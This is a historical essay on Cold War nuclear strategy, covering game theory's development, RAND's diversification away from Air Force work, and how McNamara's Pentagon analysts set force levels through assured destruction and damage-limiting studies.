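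Research on command and control is the strongest of these counterexamples because it changed the theory of retaliation. Steinbruner, Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair studied the warning systems, communications and people that connect a president to the weapons. As Walt explains, the early strategists had usually assumed that forces would obey national leaders. The later studies suggested that civilian leaders had only limited knowledge and control of American nuclear operations.

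In the example of the silos, suppose that nine missiles survive but that the attack has a one-in-two chance of cutting off everyone who can order them to fire. The average number of missiles available for retaliation falls to 4.5, but the actual number is either nine or none. Stronger silos and more missiles do nothing to protect the command system. A government that fears losing that system has a reason to fire early, or to let military commanders fire without further orders. Delegating the authority makes retaliation more certain but also makes an unauthorized or mistaken attack more likely.

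The early strategists had seen part of the problem. Wohlstetter listed receiving the order as one of his six hurdles, and the fail-safe procedure dealt with one part of it. Going further in 1966 required no new branch of mathematics, but an outsider needed information about how the command system worked, and much of that was secret. Bracken's book came out in 1983 and Blair's in 1985, about a quarter of a century after Wohlstetter's list, and a lack of possible ideas is a poor explanation for that gap.

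### What the arms control agency paid for

Almost as soon as the golden age ended, game theory also provided at least the beginning of a mathematical answer to the problem of not knowing how much the other side cares. Early game theorists usually assumed that each player knew the other's preferences. John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, showed how to analyze games in which players don't. He extended Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others', to these games of incomplete information (background paper for the economics Nobel Prize, 2005).

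Harsanyi treated a player with unknown preferences as one of several possible "types". Each player assigns probabilities to the other's types and chooses the action that does best on average. Suppose Soviet leaders don't know whether the American government is the type that would fight for Berlin. Taking the city is worth 1 to them if the Americans give way and −20 if the Americans fight. If they put the chance of a fight at 10 percent, their expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and they should leave the city alone. At 2 percent it is 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, and they should take it. They break even when the chance of a fight is 1 in 21.

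Brodie had asked only for a good chance of retaliation, and with this method a theorist can say how good that chance has to be. The method also lets theorists study bluffing precisely. A government that would never fight has good reason to copy the easy gestures of one that would, so its opponent should learn something only from acts that would require too much sacrifice or risk from a bluffer. Schelling had understood much of this without the mathematics.

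The United States government paid for closely related work. Between 1965 and 1968 the mathematicians Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied arms control negotiations under a contract with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The contract went through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm for which Harsanyi also consulted. The negotiators in Geneva met repeatedly, and neither side knew exactly what weapons the other had. An American proposal in one round might therefore reveal information that the Soviets could use in the next.

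Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found that, over a long series of such encounters, a player can use private information only as far as it is willing to reveal it. A negotiator who bargains hard every time because of a secret advantage will eventually reveal it. This was a new result about a strategic problem, and civilians produced it for an agency with a direct interest in the answer, during the years when new thinking had supposedly stopped.

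The idea was probably not available in 1966, since the bibliography in Prague University of Economics and Business' *John Charles Harsanyi* dates the first part of Harsanyi's main paper to November 1967 and the second to January 1968. A strategist who felt stuck in 1966 was therefore right that the existing tools were not good enough. *Games and Information*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, says game theory had "ground to a halt" until government-financed studies led to Harsanyi's papers. That is too strong, since Aumann had published on repeated games in 1959, but the notes are right about what was missing.

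This defense is weaker after January 1968. Walt writes that new game theory had allowed scholars to relax the assumptions of the original deterrence model, but the works he cites, by Barry O'Neill and Robert Powell, date from 1989 and 1990, about twenty years after Harsanyi. Some of the delay was technical. Even by 1980, mathematicians had fully analyzed little beyond repeated two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas both sides can gain from arms control. The reports for the arms control agency were also hard to get. People passed around mimeographed copies for years, and MIT Press did not publish the reports until 1995.

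But the Berlin example above needs only a single encounter and some elementary probability. Harsanyi's papers appeared in *Management Science*, an ordinary journal that any economist at RAND could have read. The new method could have given strategists a better way to study what each side believed about the other, but for about two decades very few of them used it. It could not have removed the contradiction at the center of extended deterrence, because a nuclear war over Berlin would have been just as suicidal.

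## Why did RAND turn from nuclear war to domestic policy?

RAND was a center of game theory in its first decade, and its strategists would once have been the obvious people to apply Harsanyi's new method to nuclear bargaining. But by the time his papers appeared, RAND's trustees had decided that it should no longer do only military research. In 1969 RAND set up an institute in New York to work on problems such as nursing shortages and fire alarms.

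The institutional explanation relies heavily on RAND's turn to domestic policy. A shift of people and money away from nuclear strategy could account for much of the slowdown, but if RAND's work on nuclear strategy was already fading, the shift was more a result than a cause.

### One client

Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND from its founding until 1967, wanted the Air Force to be its only client. In *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001), a collection of memories from people who worked for him, Ed Barlow recalls that in return for the freedom to choose its own subjects, RAND would not work for the Army or the Navy, and its staff would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. Collbohm did not want to work for the Department of Defense either. He doubted that it would last, because its civilian officials came and went.

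This arrangement made it easier for the Air Force to show RAND its plans, since RAND had no other client who might use them against the Air Force. But it also gave RAND few alternatives when the Air Force disliked its conclusions. RAND's anniversary volume gives some examples. One team questioned NATO's "tripwire" strategy for defending Europe, then waited in Paris for a week until the Supreme Allied Commander reluctantly let them present their results. In the late 1950s, another team used an imaginary conflict in Iran to study limited nuclear war. The Air Staff, which was thinking about all-out intercontinental war, delayed the release of the reports.

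David Jardini, a historian who worked in RAND's previously closed archives, dates the real souring of RAND's relations with the Air Force to the Strategic Offensive Forces Study of 1958. Barlow led the study, which advised the Air Force's chief of staff on future airpower. Kaufmann's briefings on counterforce grew out of one part of it.

By 1960 Barlow was tired of Air Force problems, and he told Collbohm that he would like to find something "perhaps more constructive" to work on. Collbohm said that he could, but that there would be no money to pay him. Barlow left RAND soon afterward. He was recalling the conversation more than thirty years later, so the details may be wrong. Still, Barlow, who led a major study of nuclear forces, wanted to leave the subject six years before the trustees changed RAND's policy.

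### Advising both sides

Collbohm was wrong about the Department of Defense. After McNamara took it over in 1961, his office began to make many of the decisions that the services had made for themselves, and former RAND analysts did much of the work. Time magazine gave the example of an Air Force request for planes, which now had to take account of everything from the cost to the taxpayer to the supply of aluminum. The Air Force had paid RAND to develop systems analysis, and McNamara's staff now used it to question what the Air Force wanted to buy. Digby writes in the anniversary volume that this sometimes strained RAND's relations with the Air Force.

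RAND was also doing more work for McNamara's office. Its contract with International Security Affairs, the part of the Pentagon that handled alliances and foreign policy, caused a separate dispute. Rowen was a deputy assistant secretary there, so RAND was advising a man who had recently been on its staff.

The Air Force and RAND both had a reasonable case. The Air Force had let RAND's analysts see its plans and weaknesses, and it did not want to pay for advice that might help civilian officials overrule it. But if RAND worked only for the Air Force, it would be advising people who had less and less say over nuclear strategy. RAND needed information from the Air Force and influence through McNamara's office, and it was becoming hard to keep both.

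### The confrontation of 1962

Congress was meanwhile attacking nonprofit contractors in general, including several that the Air Force had created. In the early 1960s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Nonprofits'* put RAND's defense contracts at about $15 million a year and described the MITRE Corporation, which worked on command and control systems, as substantially larger. RAND had avoided becoming that kind of organization. In the 1950s, senior officials asked Collbohm whether RAND would take charge of engineering the intercontinental missile, and he refused because he thought it would change RAND unacceptably. But a congressman who wanted fewer consultants had little reason to exempt RAND.

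Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, responded to this pressure by trying to bring the nonprofits under closer control, a policy that became known as the Zuckert directive. It failed with RAND. Hounshell quotes an April 1962 memorandum in which Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, reported that the only alternative Collbohm offered to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down immediately. Golden wrote that he had listened to him for over an hour and then, "with a gun at our head", accepted the old terms.

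Golden had just lost the negotiation, which may explain some of his sarcasm. Hounshell takes the episode as a sign of how much the Air Force valued RAND, and that seems right, since Zuckert could have let Collbohm carry out his threat to shut RAND down. The threat had preserved RAND's freedom, but RAND could hardly repeat it every time the contract came up for renewal. A second source of income would make RAND much safer.

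### When the trustees decided

Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS and chairman of RAND's board from 1961 to 1967, was already thinking along these lines. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), he said he wanted at least half of RAND's income to come from non-military projects, so that it could apply its skills to civilian problems. He could not remember in the same interview which aircraft company had held RAND's first contract, but he is more likely to be right about his own goal.

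Jardini also treats changes in the board's membership as part of this shift. Newton Minow, a lawyer and former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, joined in 1965 and, according to RAND (2023), stayed until 1997. His background in civilian affairs fits with Stanton's plan, but Stanton gave simpler reasons for the appointment: he thought Minow was a very bright lawyer with an inquiring mind, and he wanted someone from the Middle West.

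Jardini gives two dates for the decision to diversify. His chronology has 1965, but the abstract of his research grant, available on Grantome, says the trustees decided on July 14, 1966, to end the exclusive focus on the military and move into social welfare research. The 1966 date is better for the formal decision, because a historian would normally get an exact day from a document such as meeting minutes. It also fits the news reports better, since *Time* was still writing in 1966 of "speculation" that RAND might turn to social problems. The trustees may well have settled on the general direction in 1965.

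The occasion for that article was Collbohm's announcement that he would retire at the end of the year, at 59. *Time* and RAND's alumni both describe his departure as a retirement, but in Jardini's account the trustees removed him. Jardini's version is easy to believe, since the trustees had just adopted a policy opposite to Collbohm's. His successor, Rowen, had spent the previous five and a half years in Washington, first at the Pentagon and then at the Bureau of the Budget. Rowen told the magazine that RAND would remain important in defense planning, but also that public policy badly needed better analysis and that "Rand can do it."

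### Why social policy?

RAND's quarrel with the Air Force explains why it wanted other clients, but not why it chose to work on poverty and housing. RAND's *Our History* gives a reason that doesn't involve the quarrel. American leaders worried that the Soviet Union would exploit poverty and injustice in Africa, Asia and Latin America, so RAND studied these problems abroad. Its researchers then noticed the same problems at home.

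In 1956 the economist Charles Wolf began a RAND study of foreign aid. He argued that democracy had a better chance in poor countries where living standards were catching up with people's hopes, and he compared American aid and economic growth in South and Southeast Asia with provincial election results. Collbohm did not care for foreign aid, and after the first briefing he telephoned to say something like "Shows a lot of work, Charlie." But he did not interfere, and Princeton published the study in 1960. RAND therefore had people who could do social research long before anyone paid it to do such research at home.

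By the mid-1960s, there was demand for RAND's help with domestic policy. Lyndon Johnson's administration was starting large programs against poverty, and in 1965 it told civilian agencies to adopt the planning and budgeting system that RAND's alumni had set up in the Pentagon. Those agencies needed analysts who understood the system. According to Jardini's abstract, RAND quickly found public and private sponsors, and by 1972 its methods were central to social welfare policy. This demand probably influenced what RAND did next as much as the Air Force's hostility did. Without it, the trustees could have voted to diversify but found nobody to fund the work.

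### The New York City-RAND Institute

RAND began working for New York City in 1968, and the two formally established the New York City-RAND Institute in 1969. Its staff studied job training, rent control, the shortage of nurses in city hospitals, police deployment and water quality in Jamaica Bay. A study of lead poisoning in children led the Health Department to do more screening.

In *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, Fisher and Walker call the institute's work for the Fire Department its most successful. Alarms were increasing quickly, and adding men and equipment did little to relieve the workload. One problem was that a large fire could empty all the nearest firehouses, leaving no company close by if a second fire started in the same area. The department could move other companies into the empty firehouses, but each move left a gap somewhere else. The institute's researchers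 wrote computer models to choose which companies to move and where to send them. Walker helped build these models and shared a prize for a paper about them in 1974, so he is not a neutral judge of their success.

This was quite similar to the study of the bomber bases, in which analysts also had to place expensive equipment so that enough of it would be available where it was needed, at a reasonable cost. RAND reused other military work even more directly. It had modeled the movement of water to find out what a hydrogen bomb exploding off the East Coast would do, and it later adapted those models to help the Netherlands design a barrier against storm surges.

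The methods of systems analysis therefore transferred well, but the theory of deterrence did not, because planning for fires does not involve convincing an adversary that a threat is credible. There are also thousands of fire alarms every year, so the researchers could check their models against what actually happened, which they could not do for nuclear war. Those with mathematical training may have found this more satisfying than writing another paper on whether the Soviets would believe an American promise to Germany.

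The institute closed in 1975, when New York was close to bankruptcy. RAND had avoided depending entirely on the Air Force, but the city government was a less dependable client. By then RAND had much larger domestic projects, including a housing study with thousands of families and an experiment that enrolled 2,750 families in different health insurance plans. It had also opened a graduate school in 1970 to train students in public policy analysis.

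### Did the money and people come from nuclear strategy?

By the mid-1960s RAND had more than 1,100 employees and an annual budget of more than $23 million. *Time* reported that 95 percent of RAND's research effort was military. If money was divided in the same way as effort, a little over $1 million a year was left for everything else.

The military share fell, but more slowly than Stanton had hoped. Fisher and Walker put domestic research at nearly 30 percent of a $100 million research budget in the early 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *Rand Rethinks Itself* reported in the late 1990s that the defense share had dropped from 80 percent to 60 percent in a decade. So more than thirty years after the trustees' decision, RAND still earned most of its money from defense. These figures don't cover the 1970s, when the defense share may have been lower. The military buildup of the 1980s probably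 raised it again, and in 1984 RAND opened two centers, one for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and one for the Army.

RAND had about 1,100 employees in the early 1990s, almost the same number as in the mid-1960s. If the staff was divided in the same way as the budget, the number working outside domestic policy fell from a little over 1,000 to somewhat under 800. That decline of about a quarter took twenty-five years, a period that included the end of the Cold War, so it was much too gradual to explain why new concepts became rare around 1965.

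Most of RAND's domestic funding was also new money. New York City would not have paid for a study of deterrence if RAND had refused to work on its fire department, and RAND could not simply spend its Air Force contract on housing. Funding for nuclear strategy could still have fallen for other reasons, such as the Air Force's irritation, but then diversification would have been RAND's response to the loss.

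Domestic work could still have taken analysts away from nuclear strategy, and some of the projects were large. One study of Dutch water management, which began in 1977, took more than 125 person-years, enough to occupy all 25 of the "real strategists" Marshall counted at RAND for five years. But Dutch staff did part of the work, and studies like this mostly needed hydrologists, engineers and programmers, few of whom would otherwise have been developing new ideas about nuclear strategy.

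Many of the strategists had also left before RAND had any domestic work for them. Enthoven went to the Pentagon in 1960. Hitch and Rowen followed in 1961, the year Kahn founded the Hudson Institute. RAND's space research had lost people in a similar way. Bruno Augenstein, one of its leaders, writes in the anniversary volume that the years from 1946 to the early 1960s were a golden age. Many of the staff then moved to industry, government and the new Aerospace Corporation, and at about that time RAND began to narrow its space research. Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* puts RAND's most productive years between 1945 and 1960, when its work was still overwhelmingly military.

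Even the 95 percent overstates RAND's work on nuclear war, because some of what counted as military research had little to do with deterring the Soviet Union. Jardini points out that defense attention had already moved to limited war and counterinsurgency, and RAND moved with it. *Time* reported in 1966 that RAND's experts were studying counterinsurgency and that its teams had been in Vietnam for five years. In 1965 and 1966, four RAND analysts helped the Air Force test a light jet fighter there. They helped write the test plan, spent six months in Vietnam collecting and analyzing combat data, and wrote most of the final report.

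*RAND in Southeast Asia*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Mai Elliott's history of RAND during the Vietnam War, describes the war as an opportunity for RAND to expand beyond nuclear warfare. If the trustees had voted against social research in 1966, many of RAND's analysts would probably have worked on Vietnam instead. Diversification came too late to start the slowdown, and RAND would probably have done less work on nuclear strategy in those years even without it.

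Diversification could still have made a recovery harder. Once RAND had many clients, a young economist could build a whole career there without learning anything about nuclear weapons. RAND also lost technical expertise in 1970, when much of its Physics Department split off to form a separate company, R&D Associates. Digby thinks RAND's strategic recommendations had been credible largely because detailed technical studies supported them, and such studies are harder to do without physicists on staff. This loss may help explain why RAND did not produce a second set of concepts in the 1970s.

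### The strategic work that remained

RAND never gave up defense research. A Defense Science Board study in the 1970s still included it among the Pentagon's federal contract research centers. The broad Air Force contract also survived, though its name changed from Project RAND to Project AIR FORCE in 1976. Rowen left after the leak of the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

Some of the continuing work was directly about nuclear forces. RAND's analysts studied how to make missiles more accurate and, in secret, how the United States might make limited use of nuclear weapons. In 1982 they began building a system for simulating strategic decisions, in which either people or computer programs could play each government. In 1984 RAND published what it calls the first comprehensive assessment of how a working missile defense would affect deterrence, allies and arms control. Later in the decade Russ Shaver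 compared ways of basing the Peacekeeper missile and a smaller intercontinental missile.

Betts's view that RAND became bureaucratic and stopped producing theory gets some unintended support from an essay by Carl Builder in the Air Force volume of 1996. Builder picks one example of daring thought from each decade of RAND's work for the Air Force. He chooses the satellite for the 1940s, the study of the bomber bases for the 1950s, a floating base made of barges for the 1960s, and pilotless aircraft for the 1970s. The floating base would be useful in a limited war if no nearby country would lend an airfield. Only the 1950s example concerns nuclear deterrence, although Builder was writing to celebrate RAND and could have chosen whatever he liked.

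His choice for the 1980s is the best evidence against Betts. Several RAND researchers argued that precise non-nuclear weapons could replace nuclear ones against many strategic targets. This was a substantial idea about strategy, since a president who can destroy a target without a nuclear weapon has less need to threaten nuclear war. It grew out of studies in the early 1970s on attacking air bases without nuclear weapons. The Strategic Air Command repeatedly rejected the idea, and its supporters felt vindicated by the air campaign against Iraq in 1991. So RAND's analysts could still tell the Air Force something it did not want to hear, which one would not expect of a contractor that only did as its clients asked.

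Betts is more convincing about the bureaucracy. Builder, who joined RAND at the end of the 1960s, writes that people with new ideas first had to get past specialists who felt threatened and managers nervous about upsetting clients. He adds that RAND had always had such obstacles. But Collbohm had only one client, and he had been willing to close RAND rather than give in to it. His successors had to satisfy many sponsors, each of whom usually wanted an answer to a particular problem.

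## What happened when the Pentagon hired the strategists?

McNamara brought several of RAND's analysts into the Pentagon in 1961, five years before RAND's trustees voted to diversify. Given that timing, their move is more likely than RAND's domestic work to have slowed new theory around 1965. The economist Charles Hitch became comptroller and took charge of the defense budget. Enthoven, who had arrived a year earlier, worked under him and in 1965 became the first Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis. Rowen went to the office that handled alliances. Kaufmann came as a consultant and served seven secretaries of defense, according to *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that draws on his papers. He drafted many of the secretaries' speeches and memoranda and called himself a "ghost-writer."

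### Strategy in the budget

Hitch's main tool was program budgeting, which groups weapons by what they are for and shows what each group will cost over several years. The September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* listed the Air Force's bombers and Minuteman missiles in one table with the Navy's Polaris missiles, with numbers for every year through 1967. The forces McNamara wanted would cost $31.3 billion over five years. The services had asked for nearly $10 billion more, and he refused because he thought the extra weapons would destroy few extra targets.

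This was the first of the draft presidential memoranda, in which McNamara's staff argued each year for the size of the forces. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who worked in the Pentagon at the time, jokes in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that such a document was neither a draft nor a memorandum and did not go to the president. He exaggerates a little, since the budget director quoted one to Lyndon Johnson in December 1963.

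Enthoven wrote the part on nuclear forces, usually about 30 pages, and Kent, who often argued with him, admired how clear it was. Hitch, McNamara and Harold Brown, the director of defense research, went through it line by line. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could comment but had no veto. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, they objected to some of the reasoning in November 1962 and underlined a passage that the draft had left out when quoting an Air Force study. A separate draft memorandum on general purpose forces covered Army divisions and tactical aircraft. The series lasted until the Nixon administration.

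The first memorandum still contained a good deal of strategy. In it, McNamara chose among the main positions in the debate over extended deterrence. He rejected a "minimum deterrence" force, which could destroy Soviet cities in retaliation but do little else, partly because it would weaken the American promise to defend allies. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Such a force could not find submarines at sea, would probably provoke an arms race, and would take money from the forces in Europe.

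Four years later the questions were narrower. In *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara named seven major issues, all about whether to buy, keep or develop something: better Minutemen, bombers, missile defenses, a new interceptor, civil defense, devices for getting past Soviet defenses, and a new submarine missile. Budgeting had led to such questions from the start. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* (November 1961) listed the main policy issues in the defense budget. The first was whether the nuclear program was too small, as the services thought, too big, as some of Kennedy's staff thought, "or about right".

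### Assured destruction as a place to stop

Counterforce, which McNamara had favored at first, was a poor guide to how much to buy because it had no natural limit. In 1961 his planners counted 200 urban and industrial targets in the Soviet Union for both 1965 and 1967, but they expected the number of hardened missile sites to rise over those two years from 200–500 to 400–1,100. Every new Soviet missile gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more of its own, which was one reason McNamara turned against counterforce, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also doubted that it could work. The National Security Archive reports that he told Kennedy in 1962 that even the force the Air Force wanted would leave 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles after an American strike in 1968.

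The choice of measure, RAND's old specification problem, now affected decisions about billions of dollars. The 1961 memorandum compared McNamara's force for 1967 with the services' force, assuming that the Soviet Union struck first and nearly everything went badly for the United States. Both would destroy 68 percent of the industrial floor space in the larger Soviet cities, but McNamara's would destroy 43 percent of the unprotected intercontinental missile sites and the services' 97 percent. The extra $10 billion for the services' force looked wasted if the measure was cities and quite useful if it was missile sites, although many of the missiles might already have been launched.

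Assured destruction settled it in favor of cities. The standard became the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry in retaliation. Enthoven and Smith (1971), in *How Much Is Enough?*, published the calculations of the Systems Analysis office, where both had worked. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives these results for warheads equivalent to one megaton each:

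| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second hundred | 6 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

The second hundred warheads would kill less than half as many people as the first hundred and destroy less than a quarter as much industry. Beyond 200, the returns diminished sharply compared with the cost. Each additional warhead would do less damage because an attacker would hit the largest cities first and then smaller towns. In 1961 McNamara's staff estimated that the 170 largest Soviet cities held about 80 percent of the country's industrial floor space, but only about 50 million of its 210 million people.

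Two hundred delivered warheads therefore met the standard, but the arsenal had to be much larger because many weapons would never reach their targets. In 1965 the planners calculated the cost of assured destruction based on a requirement to deliver 400 warheads. By 1967 the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that 400 of them would do more damage than his standard required.

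Officials had used the curve from an earlier version of the calculation in a real decision. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, attached a table from McNamara's latest draft to his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*. The table estimated how much damage American forces could do in 1969, after a Soviet first strike, with different numbers of Minutemen. The standard for damage was then 30 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry.

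| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, bombers and submarines could meet the standard without any Minutemen. In the pessimistic case, 1,000 was the smallest number in the table that met it. Going from 1,000 to 1,400 would have cost about $1.8 billion at the 1961 purchase price and raised the share of the population killed by two or three percentage points. Gordon wanted to slow the program and save $571 million in the 1965 budget. McNamara was then planning on 1,200 missiles, and by November 1965 the approved number was 1,000.

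The curve probably only partly determined the number. It was more useful for rejecting a force of 2,400 missiles than for justifying one of 1,000. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 because Congress would accept it, and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. In the passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes, Bundy says the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles. McNamara also adjusted the standard, lowering the population figure from 30 percent to between 20 and 25, after which even 950 missiles would have passed the pessimistic test.

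The estimates of industrial damage also depended on how the analysts defined industry. In 1965 they stopped giving special weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, and the estimated damage fell even though neither side's weapons had changed.

Nobody had a theory of why losing a fifth of the population would deter Soviet leaders and losing a tenth would not. Enthoven and Smith called the standard a judgment by the secretary, which the president and Congress had accepted. McNamara wrote in 1965 that he could not say precisely how much destruction was enough, and did not need to. This was reasonable for setting a budget. But officials had now answered Brodie's old question of what it takes to deter an attack with a percentage, and once they had agreed on it they had little reason to reopen the question.

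### How government work could slow theory

The simplest thing the strategists lost at the Pentagon was time. RAND's study of the bomber bases had taken years. In early 1964 Enthoven's office set up a group under Frank Trinkl to examine 18 issues in nuclear strategy. Some of the people called in had no place to work. Kent thought 18 issues were far too many and suggested combining several of them into one serious study of how to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. Trinkl answered that he didn't have the time.

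The audience also changed. Enthoven and Rowen's *Defense Planning and Organization*, a 56-page chapter published in 1961, was written for professional economists, who could criticize it and assign it to students. Enthoven's later memoranda were secret, and he wrote them to win a decision before the budget went to Congress. Parts of them are still secret. The State Department's published version of McNamara's late-1966 *Draft Memorandum* to Johnson leaves out the table of damage to the Soviet Union, though McNamara gave Congress such figures in January 1968. So outsiders could get the main numbers within a few years, but they could not follow the argument while it was going on.

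Officials also had positions to defend. Li finds that Kaufmann argued more boldly for spending on conventional rather than nuclear forces after he left for Brookings, which suggests that he had held back while writing for the secretaries of defense.

Kent had a similar experience as an officer. In the mid- to late 1960s, three of McNamara's analysts criticized the planning behind the SIOP. They said it was "ridiculous" to aim 200 warheads at suspected missile defenses around Tallinn, Estonia. The Air Force's chief of staff told Kent to show the analysts were wrong, though Brown, by then Secretary of the Air Force, warned him against a whitewash.

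Kent imagined an attack with 1,000 warheads against 40 defensive sites, each with 15 interceptors that hit their targets 80 percent of the time. If the attackers ignored the sites, the 600 interceptors would destroy 480 warheads and 520 would get through. If they first fired 160 warheads at the sites, 696 of the rest would get through. If they first fired 200, 694 would. So 200 was close to the best number to fire at the sites, and the critics' report went no further.

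The calculation was good, but it assumed that the sites were missile defenses and depended on the number of interceptors, which nobody knew. Kent was surprised that the analysts never challenged his assumptions. He had also chosen to refute the easiest of their ten or so complaints. Although this was excellent staff work, it did little to establish whether the war plan was sound.

McNamara had less reason to listen to outsiders because they lacked information that insiders had. Much of the outsiders' work was a response to official doctrine. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, for example, is best known for adding "mutual" to "assured destruction" as an insult, so that the initials spelled MAD.

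RAND helped spread the method by teaching short courses on systems analysis to senior officers and officials and publishing the lectures. As a result, more people could check a force calculation, but they would not necessarily question whether it was the right calculation to make.

### Kent's damage-limiting study

Government work also had advantages, and Kent's study is the best example. When Trinkl turned down his proposal, Brown told Kent to do the study himself. McNamara saw some early charts and ordered all the services and the civil defense office to take part, which no professor could have arranged.

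A contractor used census data to draw circles with a radius of about five miles, roughly the area that a one-megaton bomb would devastate. Kent's team ranked the circles by population, and the top two were in Manhattan. The team assumed that the Soviet Union would aim each missile where it would do the most damage, and that it would adjust its attack to any American defense, because assuming a fixed attack would have made the defenses look better than they were.

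The United States could limit damage with shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, antisubmarine warfare, or attacks on Soviet missiles and bases. The team plotted the number of survivors against the money spent on each. Suppose, for example, that another billion dollars would save three million people through shelters but only one million through bomber defense. A planner should then move money from bomber defense to shelters until the next billion would save the same number of people through either. The team used this method to estimate that 70 percent of Americans could survive a particular Soviet attack if the United States spent $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defense.

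Kent then asked what would happen if the Soviet Union bought more missiles in response. The published report said that to keep survival at 70 percent, the United States would have to spend about 80 cents for each dollar the Soviets spent. That looked affordable, but the team had converted rubles at the official exchange rate. When they assumed instead that a Soviet missile cost about as much as an American one, the figure rose to about two dollars, and at 90 percent survival it was probably six.

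Kent says that McNamara saw the corrected figures and concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. Even success at the 70 percent level would mean some 60 million dead. McNamara suggested negotiating a treaty to limit nationwide missile defenses, which could lead to limits on offensive weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1972.

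McNamara wrote in 1965 that the previous year's memorandum had named limiting damage as one of two basic aims, so Kent seems to be wrong in recalling that it quietly disappeared from the 1964 memorandum as an objective. But Kent is right about the money. In 1965 McNamara turned down the Army's plan to deploy a missile defense system, which would have needed a total investment of $15.7 billion.

His staff had also extended Kent's reasoning. They estimated that a $35.7 billion damage-limiting program could reduce American deaths in a Soviet first strike from at least 130 million to between 50 and 80 million. If the Soviet Union responded to the program with a much larger force, deaths would rise to between 75 and 100 million, and the United States would have to spend almost $12 billion more just to keep its ability to retaliate.

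Schelling and Halperin had already made the general case for arms control, but Kent gave a specific reason to limit defenses. Killing people was cheaper than protecting them, so each side could cancel out the other's defenses by buying more missiles. This was a strategic idea as well as a calculation, and Kent's team developed it inside the Pentagon with data that few outsiders could have obtained.

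Official data also made some older ideas more precise. Wohlstetter had said that only the forces that survive an attack count. In 1966 McNamara's staff calculated how survival changed the cost of missiles. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on a Minuteman II and $14.2 million on a Polaris. But after a heavy Soviet attack on land bases, each thousand pounds that was still usable would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

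Officials could change their minds, too. Enthoven had planned no warheads for Soviet missile silos because he expected the silos to be empty by the time the United States retaliated. Kent's team showed that one warhead per silo was worthwhile even if only a fifth of the silos still held missiles, and Enthoven accepted this. The Air Force's representative wanted two warheads per silo and accused Kent of betraying the service. General Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff, opened a meeting on the dispute by saying he meant to demote Kent to colonel, but he didn't do so.

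### Did government service end the theorizing?

The men McNamara hired had mostly done their best-known theoretical work before they entered government. Kaufmann wrote his essay on what makes a deterrent threat credible in 1954 and gave his counterforce briefings before 1961. McNamara wanted them because they already had ideas he could use. Enthoven is the most likely real loss to strategic theory, because he was only about 30 when he arrived and later moved to health economics. He might have written something important about deterrence at a university, but he was already more interested in budgets and choices among weapons than in Schelling's kind of theory.

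The strategists who stayed out of government are better evidence. Schelling, Kahn, Wohlstetter and Brodie never took full-time posts in McNamara's Pentagon, though they had contacts there. Kahn and Schelling published major books in 1965 and 1966, so the hiring of their colleagues in 1961 did not stop them. Yet after 1966 these four also produced few new basic concepts in nuclear strategy. Government work can't directly explain this, because none of them had a defense budget to prepare.

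Hiring the strategists may have had an indirect effect by changing which questions seemed worth asking. McNamara needed to know how many missiles to request, and his analysts gave him a better answer than the military services did. The defense of Europe was harder to quantify, because analysts could estimate how many warheads would reach their targets but not whether a president would use them to defend Germany. An analyst who wanted to influence the next year's budget therefore had good reason to work on other questions.

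## How far did Vietnam discredit the civilian strategists?

Schelling, Kahn, Wohlstetter and Brodie stayed out of McNamara's Pentagon, but by 1967 critics were blaming their theories for the bombing of North Vietnam. The war also made military research unpopular at universities and took analysts away from nuclear questions. In 1971 it led a former RAND analyst to leak the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

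Years of failure in Vietnam could have prolonged the slowdown in nuclear strategy, but they came too late to start it. New concepts became rare at about the time the American escalation began. At the end of 1964 the United States had only about 23,000 military personnel in South Vietnam, and it did not begin sustained bombing of the North until March 1965. By 1968 it had more than half a million personnel in the South.

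### Critics before the escalation

Two of the most thorough attacks on the strategists had little to do with Vietnam. One was *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), by Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and expert on game theory. Tomas Rangil (2006) places him in the same circle of conflict researchers as Schelling. Rapoport accepted the mathematics but objected to what strategists thought they could do with it.

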